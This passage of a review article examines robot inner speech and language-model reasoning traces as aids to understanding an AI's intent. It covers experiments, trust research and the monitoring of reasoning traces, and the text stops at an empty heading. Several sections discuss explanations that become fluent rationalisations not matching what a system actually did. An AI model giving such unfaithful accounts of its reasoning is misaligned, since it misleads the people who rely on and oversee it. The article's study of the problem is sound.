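# AI inner speech and dialogue as aids to understanding an AI's intent and reaching compromise

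## What is AI inner speech, and what is it supposed to do for a team?

AI inner speech is language that an artificial system produces for its own use while it works out what to do. The term comes from psychology, where inner speech means people's silent talk to themselves. Roboticists, notably a group at the University of Palermo, have built robots that speak some of this language aloud. Large language models do something comparable when they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. The roboticists hope that being able to follow a robot's reasoning will help its human teammates understand what it is about to do, judge better when to rely on it, and settle disagreements with it.

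An experiment in *What robots want?* (Pipitone and Chella, 2021) gives an example of AI inner speech. Pepper, a humanoid robot, had the etiquette for setting an informal lunch table stored in its memory, including a rule that the napkin goes on the plate. Its human partner told it to place the napkin on the fork. Pepper repeated the order to itself out loud, asked itself "What does the etiquette require?", and announced that the position broke the rule. It then asked the partner, "Sorry, do you desire that?" When the partner said yes, Pepper replied, "Ok, I prefer to follow your desire" and went ahead. Only one person took part in the experiment, so the exchange is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

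Still, the partner has learned that Pepper understood the order, that it has a rule against it, and that the rule is flexible. A moving arm would not have shown any of this. These facts make up much of the robot's intent, meaning its goal, its next action and its reason for that action.

### Talking to oneself

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky traced inner speech back to conversation. A caregiver talks a child through a task, the child later talks itself through it out loud, and eventually the talk goes silent. Psychologists call the out-loud stage private speech. In *Inner Speech*, a review of the research, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) report that private speech emerges around the age of two or three, peaks at about five and then declines as silent self-talk grows, though some adults keep the habit. Jean Piaget, who described private speech first, took it as a sign that young children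 cannot yet adapt what they say to a listener. Vygotsky thought it helped children carry out tasks. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, a philosophical essay on language models, Buckner gives the example of a rhyme about rabbit ears and a log that helps a child keep the steps of tying shoes in order.

How much adults rely on inner speech depends on the task. To test this, experimenters block inner speech by having people repeat something, such as the days of the week, while they do a task, and see whether they do worse. People show less self-control when inner speech is blocked. In one study that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, they more often responded when they should have held back. People also get worse at switching between rules, mostly when the task gives no clear reminder of which rule comes next. The evidence that inner speech helps with planning is decent for children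 but patchy for adults. One experiment found that adults needed more moves to solve a puzzle with rings and pegs when they could not talk to themselves, but another found no effect. Logical reasoning does not seem to need inner speech, even when the material is verbal.

Some people report almost no inner speech. In a study that Buckner discusses, they did worse at judging rhymes and holding words in memory but showed no clear deficit in switching between tasks. So even in people, inner speech is only one of several tools for thinking, and someone who could hear it would not hear everything that goes into a decision.

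The eavesdropper would also have trouble following it. Vygotsky argued that speech gets shorter as it becomes internal, because the thinker already knows the topic. The single word "interview", said silently, can stand for an appointment, the nerves about it and the need to prepare. In Fernyhough's later version of the theory, this condensed form is the default, and people return to fuller sentences under stress or when a problem gets hard.

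### Inner speech that somebody else can hear

Inner speech may improve a machine's decisions, but it tells the machine's partner nothing unless the machine speaks or displays it, and then it is no longer inner. The audible version is usually called overt self-talk, and the closest human behavior is the way a five-year-old describes aloud what they are doing.

Even that commentary can change when someone is listening. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds doing an unfamiliar sorting task explained themselves out loud more when another person was in the room, while their mumbled, half-finished remarks stayed at the same level. People tend to adapt what they say aloud to whoever can hear it. There is no reason to expect robot designers to be an exception, since they choose the robot's sentences, or at least the instructions that produce them, with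 a listener in mind.

Designers differ on whether the user should hear a robot's inner speech. Pipitone and Chella let the partner hear Pepper's deliberation. *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction* (Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues, 2026) describes JANUS, a design for assistive robots in which inner speech is a control channel that the user need not hear. The robot uses it to check whether a request is complete and whether it has enough information to act. A separate module composes the outer speech, which consists of the answers, questions and reports that the user receives. The argument for this separation is that designers can tune the private text for checking and the public text for clarity. However, the user then depends on the public text to reflect the system's internal process accurately, so JANUS has a rule tying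 the robot's claims to the evidence it has retrieved.

AI inner speech can help a team whether or not machines are conscious. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough define human inner speech as the subjective experience of language without audible articulation. The AI version serves the same function without requiring the experience. Pipitone and Chella hope that self-talk will lead towards a model of self-consciousness in robots, but the partner at the lunch table learns the same thing about the napkin whether or not it does.

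### Deliberating, narrating, explaining

A robot that talks about its decision may be deliberating, narrating or explaining, and the three are easy to confuse because they can sound alike.

Deliberation is language that affects the decision. Belcamino, Carfi and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance*, built a version of the Pepper robot that advises people on meals. Its inner-speech module, a language model, checks each request for missing information. If someone asks the robot to register a new user and gives only a name, the module halts the process and has the robot ask for the missing details. If the module had generated text marking the request as complete, the robot would have queried its database instead.

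Narration accompanies an action that the system has chosen by other means. When the partner in the table-setting experiment simply asked for the napkin, Pepper said "I'm using the right arm" as it reached. Pepper also reached for the napkin when its self-talk was switched off, so the narration may help somebody nearby, but it wasn't necessary for choosing the action.

An explanation comes after the decision. To plan a meal, the dietary robot passes the list of safe dishes to a logic solver, a program that searches for the combination closest to the user's nutritional targets. The search uses no sentences. Another language-model module then describes the result to the user, including the calories and the distance from each target.

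One way to tell deliberation from narration and explanation is to remove or alter the words and see whether the action changes. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Faulty deliberation is likely to cause faulty behaviour, which someone may notice. Narration and explanation can stop matching the real cause of an action while the action stays the same. Belcamino and colleagues warn in their account of JANUS that even when a system produces its reasoning and explanation in a single step, the explanation can become a fluent rationalisation that does not match what the system retrieved or checked.

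A language model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before it answers. A rationale is the set of reasons a user sees beside the answer, and it may or may not come from the trace. Researchers still disagree about how much the trace itself influences the answer.

### Common ground, calibrated trust and compromise

In these studies, a person works with an AI teammate, a system that shares the task and makes some of its own decisions. Overt self-talk is meant to make the system more transparent, so that its partner can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The larger hope depends on three further ideas.

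The idea of common ground comes from the study of conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. Their example is a piano duet, in which the players must agree on the piece and keep adjusting to each other's timing and loudness. For knowledge to be mutual, each partner must also know that the other has it. Pepper and its partner may both know that napkins go on plates, but until one of them brings it up, neither has reason to assume the other knows it. Grounding is the process of checking, confirming and repairing understanding until a belief is shared. People do this through naturalistic dialogue, the ordinary back-and-forth of questions and corrections, which self-talk alone does not provide.

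Trust calibration comes from research on automation. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Trust guides how much people rely on a system when it is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, to understand fully. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Lee and See call such inappropriate reliance misuse, and they call the rejection of capable automation disuse. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that in a shared task the person relies on the system as much as its reliability warrants. For an unreliable system, this means trusting it less.

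An acceptable compromise is a course of action that neither side first proposed and that each finds better than failing to agree. For a machine, "finds better" can simply mean that the option better satisfies the goals and rules in its program. The lunch-table scene does not meet this definition because Pepper gave way. The partner's "yes" raised the benefit that Pepper's program attached to the forbidden action, and Pepper carried out the original order. It would not have been a compromise either if the partner had heard about the etiquette and accepted the plate, since the partner would then have given way. A compromise might have been to put the napkin beside the fork, if the partner only wanted it within reach of the left hand and the etiquette was flexible enough to allow it.

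Giving way is often the right behaviour for a household robot, but it takes very little understanding, since the robot only needs to know that the order stands. Finding a compromise, such as putting the napkin beside the fork, requires someone to know why the partner wants it moved and how firm the etiquette is. Hearing the robot's deliberation could help with this. Pepper's etiquette comes from its programmers, and a partner who bargains with a robot is often, in effect, bargaining with the people who wrote its rules.

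### From hearing to agreement

Researchers seldom state the whole claim in one place, but it has several steps. A person hears the system deliberate and forms a picture of its intent. They then adjust how much they rely on it, perhaps letting Pepper handle the forks unsupervised but watching it whenever a request falls outside its etiquette rules. They also see where its goals differ from their own. At the lunch table, the obstacle is an etiquette rule, which calls for a different remedy than a broken gripper would. Knowing this, the person proposes something that both sides can accept.

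Any of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. Someone may follow every word and still wrongly predict what the robot will do next, or understand the conflict and find that no middle option exists. The steps also don't always form a chain, because two parties can compromise without either changing how much it trusts the other. All of this assumes that the spoken words match what drives the system. If they don't, someone who listens closely will be misled more than someone who has stopped paying attention.

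### Two routes to trust

In *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) give the fullest theoretical case that an AI's overt self-talk should raise human trust. They expect it to do so in two main ways.

One purpose of inner speech is transparency. During a joint task, a robot's self-talk would reveal the reasoning, goals and plans behind its actions, so its behaviour would no longer be unpredictable. If a step proves impossible because an object is out of reach, the partner hears the robot weigh alternatives and can join in the new plan. Transparency might also help trust recover after a mistake. Geraci and colleagues cite an assembly-task experiment in which people blamed a robot less if it explained its unexpected behaviour.

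The other is human-likeness. People talk to themselves, so a robot that does the same should seem more like a person, and people tend to trust machines that seem like people. (The paper has a subsidiary argument too: a robot that hears its own speech gets its plan as a second input, may perform better for it, and so may deserve more trust.)

The two routes lead to the same result only when the robot deserves more trust than it gets. Geraci and colleagues cite studies in which a more human-like interface raised trust although its information and reliability were identical to those of a plainer one. Raising trust without raising reliability improves calibration only if people had trusted the system too little. They also cite a study in which children saw a robot as less human and trusted it less when it was open about its lack of human psychological processes. This result suggests that honest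 disclosure about a machine can reduce the human-likeness that had supported people's trust, although Geraci and colleagues take it as a sign that transparency can make automation seem more human.

A single line of self-talk can both inform the partner and make the robot more charming. In another table-setting trial, the partner asked for a fork that was already on the table, and Pepper said, "Mmmm, is my knowledge wrong?" The question shows that the robot has found a mismatch and is unsure whether it or the partner is mistaken, while the "Mmmm" adds charm but little information.

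Geraci and colleagues call their argument speculative, and nobody had tested it at the time. The same five researchers later tested it with a control group in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023). In any such test, people who say they trust a talking robot more may have understood it better or merely come to like it. Only comparing how much they rely on the robot with how reliable it is can show whether the extra trust was deserved.

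## How is an AI made to think aloud?

In the Palermo group's first system for making the robot Pepper deliberate out loud, programmers stored the sentences in advance. Newer robots use a language model to write them on the spot, and one recent system keeps its inner speech silent. These choices affect whether a listener hears the robot deliberating or only narrating.

### A robot that hears itself

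Pipitone and Chella built Pepper's self-talk from two existing pieces of software. ACT-R is a program that cognitive scientists use to model human thinking, with separate modules for functions such as memory, hearing and speech. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is commonly used to control robots, and here it moves Pepper's arms.

ACT-R runs on production rules, each of which triggers an action when a particular item appears in a particular module. Its declarative memory holds facts about the table, the utensils, the etiquette and the robot's condition, along with the sentences Pepper can say about them.

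The self-talk comes from a loop. Speech recognition turns the partner's request into text, and the hearing module picks out the keywords and labels them. A rule uses the labels to fetch a related sentence from declarative memory. The speech module says this sentence aloud and also sends it back to the hearing module, marked as an internal sound. Pepper then processes its own remark as it would one from outside. Another rule matches the remark and fetches another sentence from memory, and the loop repeats until no rule produces anything more to say.

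When Pepper is told "Give me the napkin", its hearing module finds two keywords, "give" and "napkin". Memory supplies their meanings, and Pepper infers "I have to pick the napkin", because it must pick the napkin up before handing it over. It then says "Where is the napkin?" The question comes back in through the hearing module, and a rule for where-questions passes it to memory. Memory returns "I did not pick it before. I can pick it now!" and the code nap21, which identifies a stored movement. Two more rules make Pepper say "I'm trying to pick the napkin" and "I'm using the right arm". A final rule makes ROS run nap21, which moves the arm.

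All this took 29 seconds from the request to the start of the movement. With the self-talk switched off, Pepper went from keywords to movement in five seconds. Pipitone and Chella counted both attempts as successful and transparent, and they acknowledge that for such a simple request the commentary mostly adds delay.

The loop has an extra step when a request conflicts with etiquette. When the partner asks for the napkin on the fork, Pepper finds no fact in memory that puts napkins on forks, and this mismatch triggers a rule that makes it ask the partner for confirmation. Pepper then listens for a yes or a no, the only answers it can use at that point. With the self-talk off, it detects the same mismatch but never asks, and either does nothing or breaks the etiquette without comment. Pepper completed more of its 60 trials with self-talk on, but it is hard to say why, because switching off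 the self-talk also removes the question to the partner, and asking may have helped more than deliberating.

Pepper can parse a verb, an object and a location, but not much else. The programmers tell it what is on the table at the start of each trial, so it does not look for itself. It also can't learn by talking to itself, since its knowledge is fixed. But anyone who wonders why Pepper said something can look up the rule that produced it. The group used a scripted version of the self-talk for a later study with 51 people.

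### Talking itself into a mood

The Palermo group has since applied the loop to emotion. Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella (2026), in *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion*, had Pepper talk through a situation to gather the facts it needs to compute an emotional state. The state is a label, such as "happy" or "annoyed", which Pepper then announces, and they do not claim that the robot feels anything.

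This version builds its sentences from an ontology, a structured map of concepts and the relations between them. The sentences sound more like a status log than like somebody thinking. When the partner says "take the plate", Pepper looks up the matching concepts and says "Request for action take plate with position left box". Pepper hears its own sentence and retrieves which arm would do the job and the fact that this arm is hot. Further rounds add the risk of a bad outcome, the partner's tone of voice and the background noise. The loop stops when nothing new turns up, or after two steps of association.

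In one worked example, the partner asks in a harsh voice for the bread plate to go where the water glass belongs. Pepper notes a "rule infringement", to which the programmers have assigned a 90% likelihood of a bad outcome. A good battery takes off 10 points and working parts take off another 10, leaving 70%. Two numbers then go into the formulas. The first, *x*, is the change in this likelihood since the last check, here 0.7. The second, *k*, describes the surroundings and combines noise with the partner's facial expression and tone. Here it is −1.5. From these the program computes

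- controllability, or how far the robot could change the outcome: *C* = −1/(|*k*|*x*) + *x*² = −0.46
- changeability, or how far outside events could change it: *M* = |*k*|*x* = 1.05

It subtracts *M* from *C*, then subtracts 1 because the outcome is undesirable and 0.31 because the plate would be far from its proper place. It adds 1 because there is still a chance to correct the mistake. The total, −1.82, measures how unpleasant the situation is. Combined with a score for battery level and temperature, it puts Pepper closest to "annoyed" on a standard map of emotions.

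According to the formulas, a neutral voice would leave Pepper in a worse mood than a harsh one, with *k* at −0.5 and a total of about −3.02. Pipitone and colleagues meant disorderly surroundings to lower controllability, but in the formula a larger |*k*| raises it. Every sentence Pepper spoke was accurate, but anyone who hears it say "Voice harsh" and then announce that it is annoyed will wrongly assume that the tone of voice made things worse.

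The researchers compared the model's output over the course of stressful episodes with questionnaire norms for healthy adults. Its trends were closer to the human ones than those of EMA, an older computer model of emotion (an average error of 0.83 against 1.13). But EMA uses different formulas, and the comparison did not include the same model without inner speech, so it can't show that the inner speech helped.

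### Language models write the words

In the dietary robot of Belcamino and colleagues, several modules use the same language model, Llama 3, with different instructions, rather than a stock of prewritten sentences. After speech recognition, an intent module identifies whether the user wants to register, ask about a dish or plan a meal, and extracts details such as names and ingredients. The inner-speech module checks the request by writing short notes, and a query module turns a complete request into a search of a database of users, dishes and allergens. The results then go to the logic solver or straight to the modules that explain them.

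The system pastes fragments of its earlier notes into later prompts as short-term memory. A badly worded note could therefore affect a later decision, much as one of Pepper's sentences affects which rule fires next. The designers allow no randomness in modules whose output other software has to read, a little in inner speech, and more in talking to the user.

The user hears questions, explanations and selected parts of the inner speech. Belcamino and colleagues timed each module on 20 prompts. Intent recognition took 2.6 seconds on average and inner speech took 1.0, so inner speech, if spoken aloud, would reach the user after about 3.6 seconds. A complete answer took about 5.6 seconds for registering or asking about a dish and 13.9 seconds for a meal plan drawn from 150 dishes, so the user could hear inner speech about ten seconds before the meal plan. With two rounds of clarification, a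 meal plan could take more than 20 seconds. Belcamino and colleagues consider this acceptable for one-off questions but too slow for natural conversation. In a separate test, they asked 14 people to work out the robot's intent from its inner speech alone.

JANUS, the 2026 system from Belcamino and colleagues, grew out of this robot. It uses what they call factored reasoning, which means splitting one large decision into smaller ones that engineers can check separately. One module picks the subject area, so the same robot could handle diets, films or travel. Another identifies the task and the details. Inner speech then has to return one of four verdicts: proceed, clarify, switch domain or reject. It may return "proceed" only if every required detail is present and valid, a condition that Belcamino and colleagues write as

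*c* = Proceed ⇒ COMP(*τ*, *θ*) = 1

Here *c* is the verdict, *τ* the task, *θ* the details collected so far, and COMP a check that equals 1 when those details are complete. If someone asks how many carbohydrates are in tiramisu, the only required detail is the dish, so the verdict is "proceed". Registering a new user also requires daily targets for calories and nutrients. If one is missing, the verdict is "clarify".

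Persistent memory can spare the user some of these questions, because an earlier conversation can supply the missing detail. JANUS keeps a list of recent exchanges, a short set of stable facts such as food intolerances, and an archive that it searches only when the other two are not enough. When the list is full, the memory module summarises the oldest exchanges and adds them to the stable facts. A correction from the user replaces the older entry.

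The rule that ties JANUS's claims to evidence should stop the robot from inventing a carbohydrate count. But it does not require the robot to say why it decided to answer or to ask a question, so a reply could follow the rule and still reveal nothing about the robot's deliberation.

Belcamino and colleagues tested the modules separately on hand-made examples, and the inner speech module correctly decided whether to go ahead in all 40. The typical delays add up to about 1.7 seconds for a clarifying question and 2.5 seconds for an answer that needs a database search, not counting speech recognition, network delays and the robot's movements. These figures also come from a different language model, so they don't show that splitting up the decision made the system faster. More importantly, the team has yet to test the whole system in conversation, where an early mistake could carry through to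 every later module.

Human raters found the system's inner speech less clear than its outer speech (3.9 versus 4.5 on a five-point scale) and less helpful for understanding its behaviour (3.6 versus 4.4). Belcamino and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to see the inner speech should probably translate it first.

### Inner speech without a listener

Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, a paper they first presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, use inner speech only to guide behaviour. Their system, MIMIC, learns tasks by imitating recorded demonstrations. Imitation systems usually learn a direct link from what they observe to what they do, which makes it hard to capture the fact that people in the same situation often act differently. MIMIC puts inner speech in between:

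*p*(*a* | *s*) = ∫ *p*(*a* | *s*, *m*) *p*(*m* | *s*) d*m*

Here *s* is the situation, *m* is the inner speech and *a* is the action. The situation makes some thoughts more likely than others, and each thought makes some actions more likely. Summing over all possible thoughts gives the overall probability of an action.

Recordings of people stacking boxes do not include their thoughts, so Trivedi and colleagues had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, invent them. It looked at eight clips at a time and described what was distinctive about each, as if it were the agent doing the task. Another program converted each description into a list of numbers. One network then learned to choose actions from the current scene and these numbers, and a second learned to generate similar numbers from recent images. When their system, MIMIC, is running, the second network updates the inner speech at fixed intervals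 and the first acts on it. This inner speech consists of numbers, so a human teammate would need another program to turn it back into words.

A designer can steer the system by replacing its initial inner speech with a typed description. Given "Grip the box from the right and rotate it counter-clockwise", a simulated robot gripped the box from the right and kept turning it. GPT-4o rated the match between descriptions and behaviour at around 4 out of 5, but it had also written the descriptions, so its ratings were not independent.

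When the task was to push a box into alignment, the version of MIMIC tuned for success succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 66% for the same kind of imitation system without inner speech. In *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, the average team score rose from 115.8 to 151.8 in one kitchen and from 215.8 to 227.6 in another. The teammates were computer models of human players, so these results don't show that people find MIMIC easier to work with.

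The descriptions accounted for only part of the improvement. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced the inner speech with random numbers in the alignment task, the system still did better than plain imitation, though not as well as with language. Some of the benefit seems to come from having an extra signal that varies, regardless of its meaning.

### Reasoning traces and what users see of them

A reasoning model produces its trace in the same way as the rest of its text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on everything before it, so the trace becomes part of the input for the answer. This resembles Pepper hearing its own sentence, except that the model takes in the whole text at each step and nobody wrote its sentences beforehand.

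Language models can think aloud if a user asks them to work step by step. Reasoning models are also trained to do it, usually through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to good scores. If the grader scores only the answer, training doesn't directly reward a reasoning trace that people can follow. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem in early 2025, when its experimental model R1-Zero mixed languages in its traces. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

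Companies differ in how much of a model's reasoning trace they show. DeepSeek's chatbot displayed the raw reasoning of its R1 model when it came out in January 2025, and anyone who runs a model with openly available weights can read the whole trace. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed ChatGPT users a summary written by a model and showed developers using its programming interface none of the reasoning. Anthropic showed raw reasoning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then started having a second model condense long traces when it released Claude 4 that May. An upgrade may therefore change how much of the reasoning a user sees, even if the model reasons as much as before.

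OpenAI gave commercial reasons for hiding o1's reasoning trace, but it also wanted to monitor the trace for signs of trouble. It argued that it therefore should not train the trace to please users or comply with its content policies, and that an untrained trace might contain things it did not want users to see. Robot designers face the same tension. The more they polish a robot's self-talk for listeners, the less it may reveal about what the system was doing beforehand.

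### If the sentence changed, would the action change?

The designs differ a good deal on this question, and the answer does not depend on how much the user gets to hear.

| Design | What the user receives | What would happen if the words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper setting the table | All of the self-talk, spoken aloud | A different rule might fire, or none |
| Pepper with emotions | Spoken facts and an emotion | The emotion could change if the new words brought up different facts |
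| Dietary robot | Questions, explanations and selected notes | Later decisions could change, because later prompts include the notes |
| JANUS | Outer speech | The action would change if the verdict changed |
| MIMIC | No words | The movement can change |
| Reasoning model | The raw trace, a summary or nothing | Changing the trace could change the answer, but changing the summary afterwards could not |

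Most of these answers come from reading the designs. MIMIC is the only system whose researchers put in different words and observed what it did. It is also the only system in the table that produces no messages for a teammate.

Whether changing one of Pepper's sentences changes its movement depends on when the change is made. If Pepper had asked "Where is the napkin?" and retrieved from memory a sentence saying it was already on the table, it would have followed a different path. By the time Pepper said "I'm using the right arm", it had already retrieved nap21, so changing "right" to "left" would have misinformed the partner without making Pepper use its left arm. Even the sentences that affect Pepper's movement work more like labels than like thoughts, because they only need to match a rule. A programmer could replace "Where is the napkin?" with nonsense, update the rule to match, and get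 exactly the same movement, but the partner would no longer understand the sentence.

In JANUS, the inner-speech module's verdict determines whether the robot goes ahead. The module also writes a rationale, but the design passes the verdict to the modules that search and reply. If the rationale listed the user's calorie target as missing but the verdict was "proceed", the robot would go ahead without asking for the target, although someone reading only the rationale would expect it to ask.

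The way reasoning models generate text allows the trace to affect the answer, but does not guarantee that any particular sentence in the trace will. A model might reach the same answer even if someone deleted half of its trace.

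## Do people understand an AI's intent better when they hear it deliberate?

Researchers have measured understanding in several ways, and the results do not all mean the same thing. The simplest way is to ask people whether they understood what the system was doing. A more demanding test is to pause the system and ask them to predict what it will do next. Researchers can also plant a mistake in the system's reasoning and see whether anyone finds it.

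Someone can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a partner who hears Pepper say "Voice harsh" and then announce that it is annoyed might rate the robot as clear but wrongly predict that a neutral voice would improve its mood. Spotting a mistake takes another kind of knowledge. Anyone who has set a table can tell that Pepper is wrong if it says the napkin goes in the glass, even if they don't know which arm it is about to move.

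Asking people to predict what a system will do next comes closest to testing whether they understand its intent. The test also needs a comparison group that sees the same behaviour without the self-talk, because people can infer a lot from movement alone. Once the robot Pepper grasps the napkin, its partner doesn't need to hear the plan. Self-talk helps most before the robot moves, or when movement can't show its reason, such as a rule of etiquette.

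### Listening to a robot learn

In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues had 108 people watch a robot learn a puzzle at the University of Naples Federico II. The robot was a Furhat, which has a projected face, and the puzzle was a simplified Towers of Hanoi with two cubes and three pillars. Each participant chose the target arrangement. The robot started from a random arrangement and learned by trial and error, moving one cube at a time. Participants watched over a video call, with a display of the robot's last move and its target. They had to press a stop button when they believed it had learned the best route.

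A third of the participants heard the robot talk to itself after each move, a third saw it react with facial expressions, and a third got facial expressions for small reactions and mostly words for larger ones.

What the robot said depended on how it was learning. It used temporal-difference learning, a method in which the robot keeps an estimate, *V*(*S*), of how much reward it can expect from each arrangement *S* of the cubes. After each move it computes an error:

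*δ* = *R* + *γV*(*S*′) − *V*(*S*)

Here *R* is the reward for the move, *S*′ is the new arrangement, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The error is positive when the move turned out better than expected and negative when it turned out worse. The robot then adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate. It earned 1 for reaching the target, lost 0.001 for each move, and lost 1 if it ran out of moves.

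The size of the error selected the phrase. Most ranges had two phrases, so that the robot would not keep repeating itself.

| Temporal-difference error | Self-talk |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | "WOW, exploring is good for me" |
| 0.1 to 1 | "Excellent" or "I am doing great" |
| 10⁻⁵ to 0.1 | "Very good" or "I am learning" |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | "Good" or "I am getting better" |
| 0 to 10⁻⁹ | "Not bad" or "I am learning in baby steps" |
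| −0.0009 to 0 | "Mhmm" or "I could have made a better choice" |
| −0.001 to −0.0009 | "This is not good" or "That is not good at all" |
| −1 to −0.001 | "It was not a good move at all" or "This move was even worse" |
| Below −1 | "From all these mistakes, I should have learned something" |

People who heard the self-talk pressed stop after fewer rounds of learning than people who saw the faces (*p* = 0.046). Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that self-talk made the robot more transparent. But the *p*-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a standard correction for comparing three pairs of groups would raise it above 0.05.

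Stopping early is a good sign only if the robot has finished learning. A better measure is the gap between when the robot's estimates settled and when the participant pressed the button, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. This result doesn't establish Angelopoulos and colleagues' claim that participants pressed stop as soon as the robot had learned, because all three groups could have been off by a similar amount. The puzzles' starting arrangements were also random and participants chose their own targets, so some robots may have had less to learn.

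The experiment had no silent group either. Self-talk may have done better than facial expressions because the expressions made the robot harder to understand. Participants found the robot more awkward when it used facial expressions than when it talked (*p* = 0.037). Angelopoulos and colleagues also cite earlier work by Matarese and colleagues in which people preferred an expressive robot to a mechanical one but misread it when it expressed doubt. Since everyone could see each move on the screen, people watching a silent robot might have judged its progress just as well.

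Adding faces to the talk made the robot seem warmer than talk alone did (*p* = 0.027) and more capable of feelings, but not measurably more transparent. The researchers had expected the combination to improve both warmth and transparency. Their result suggests that a robot can become more likeable without becoming easier to understand.

### Progress is not intent

Even if the Naples result holds up, it doesn't concern the robot's intent. From "I am getting better", a listener learns how the last move compared with the robot's expectations, but not which cube the robot will move next or why. Angelopoulos and colleagues contrast their phrases with work by Pynadath and colleagues, whose simulated robots explained their learned policy in text generated from decision trees. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, so an explanation of it comes much closer to stating intent than a remark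 about progress does.

The phrases are also a misleading guide to progress, because the robot picks them based on an error that measures surprise. Suppose that all its estimates start at zero. An early move that leads nowhere produces an error of −0.001, which is the penalty for moving, and the robot says "This is not good." The first time it reaches the target, by luck, the error is about 1 and it says "I am doing great". As it repeats the solution, it comes to expect the reward, so the error on the winning move falls to a hundredth, then to a millionth, and the praise weakens from "I am learning" to "I am getting better". By the time it has mastered the puzzle, it is saying "Not bad" and "I am learning in baby steps".

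The phrases accurately reported a number inside the robot, but that number did not mean what an ordinary listener would think the phrases meant. Someone who took them literally would think the robot did best at its first lucky success and then got worse. Perhaps participants worked out that the robot had finished learning when it stopped sounding surprised. If so, a tone that rose and fell with the error might have helped them as much as the self-talk did, but the researchers did not test one.

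### Asking people whether they understood

Evidence from questionnaires is even thinner. In Pepper's 60 lunch-table trials, Pipitone and Chella recorded transparency as yes or no. *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery* (Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later pilot study that used a scale from 0 to 5 and a task where mistakes could matter more. The researchers programmed Pepper to teach people how to lay out instruments for vascular operations, using a tablet in place of the surgical table. The two participants were a vascular surgeon and a person with no medical background.

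Each participant had one session in which Pepper talked to itself, then a session on a different operation in which it didn't. In the self-talk session, Pepper started talking when the participant picked up an instrument on the screen. For the suture scissors, it would say that surgeons use them in the middle phase to cut sutures, and that they belong on the fourth point of the second row. It would then add that cutting a suture means the patient has stitches, and continue until it retrieved no more related facts from memory. When the participant put the instrument down, Pepper commented on whether the position was right. In the other session, it only answered questions and placed instruments on request.

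The surgeon rated Pepper's transparency at 5 with self-talk and 3 without. The novice rated it at 4 and 3. Both also rated trust one point higher with self-talk.

The self-talk session always came first, so the ratings could reflect the novelty of the robot, which both participants found exciting. The wording of the questions also favored that session. One asked whether Pepper's actions were easier to understand in the first session than in the second. Another asked whether participants could better hear the robot's thoughts in the first session, and the answer was almost certain to be yes because Pepper voiced none in the second. It is unclear how the researchers turned answers to comparative questions into a separate score for each session. They also averaged the answers and rounded up, so a one-point difference could come from a difference of only a third of a point.

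A larger group and a random order would fix some of this, but the two sessions also differed in how much help they offered. With self-talk on, Pepper volunteered the correct position of each instrument and said whether the participant had found it. With self-talk off, participants had to ask. They may have preferred the self-talk session because the robot gave them the answers, and a printed label beside each instrument might have pleased them as much. Most of the remarks were also facts about instruments, such as the scissors, rather than about Pepper's own intent, and the participant was usually the one about to move something.

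The trial ended with a test in which participants placed instruments for an operation they had practised. Pipitone and colleagues meant the test to make participants aware of what they knew, and did not use it to measure their skill. Counting mistakes would have provided some evidence of learning that did not depend on participants' opinions, but it would not have shown whether they understood the robot's intent.

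People who rated JANUS found its inner speech less helpful for understanding its behaviour than the answers and questions it addressed to the user. If this holds elsewhere, a robot that needs something from its partner may do better to say so directly than to let the partner overhear it. Comparing self-talk with a robot that tells its partner its plan and reason in a sentence would therefore be a fairer test than comparing self-talk with silence.

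### When words and movements match

People can watch a robot's eyes and hands as well as listen to it. The review *Theory of mind* describes an experiment in which Staudte and Crocker showed people videos of a robot making statements such as "the sphere is next to a pyramid". The robot looked at each object 800 to 1,000 milliseconds before naming it. People were faster to confirm that a statement was correct when the robot looked at the objects it named than when it looked at other things.

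This experiment measured how quickly people could check a fact about the scene, so it bears only indirectly on intent. A more recent study, *Seeing meaning* by van Otterdijk and colleagues (2025), examined intent directly. Pipitone and colleagues cite it as showing that a match between a robot's speech and gestures significantly affects how well people intuitively understand what the robot intends. The robot wasn't thinking aloud in either study, but there is no obvious reason people would combine overt self-talk with movement differently.

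If so, the timing of self-talk matters as well as its content. Pepper avoids a mismatch between speech and movement at the lunch table by finishing its commentary before it moves, which is partly why it took so long to hand over a napkin. A robot that composes its self-talk with a language model could instead move before it speaks. The dietary robot needed about 3.6 seconds on average to understand a request and produce its inner speech. If an arm started moving after one second, the listener would hear about one action while watching the next. A designer then has to delay the movement, shorten the speech, or accept that some of the commentary will be out of date.

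### Finding the mistake in a reasoning trace

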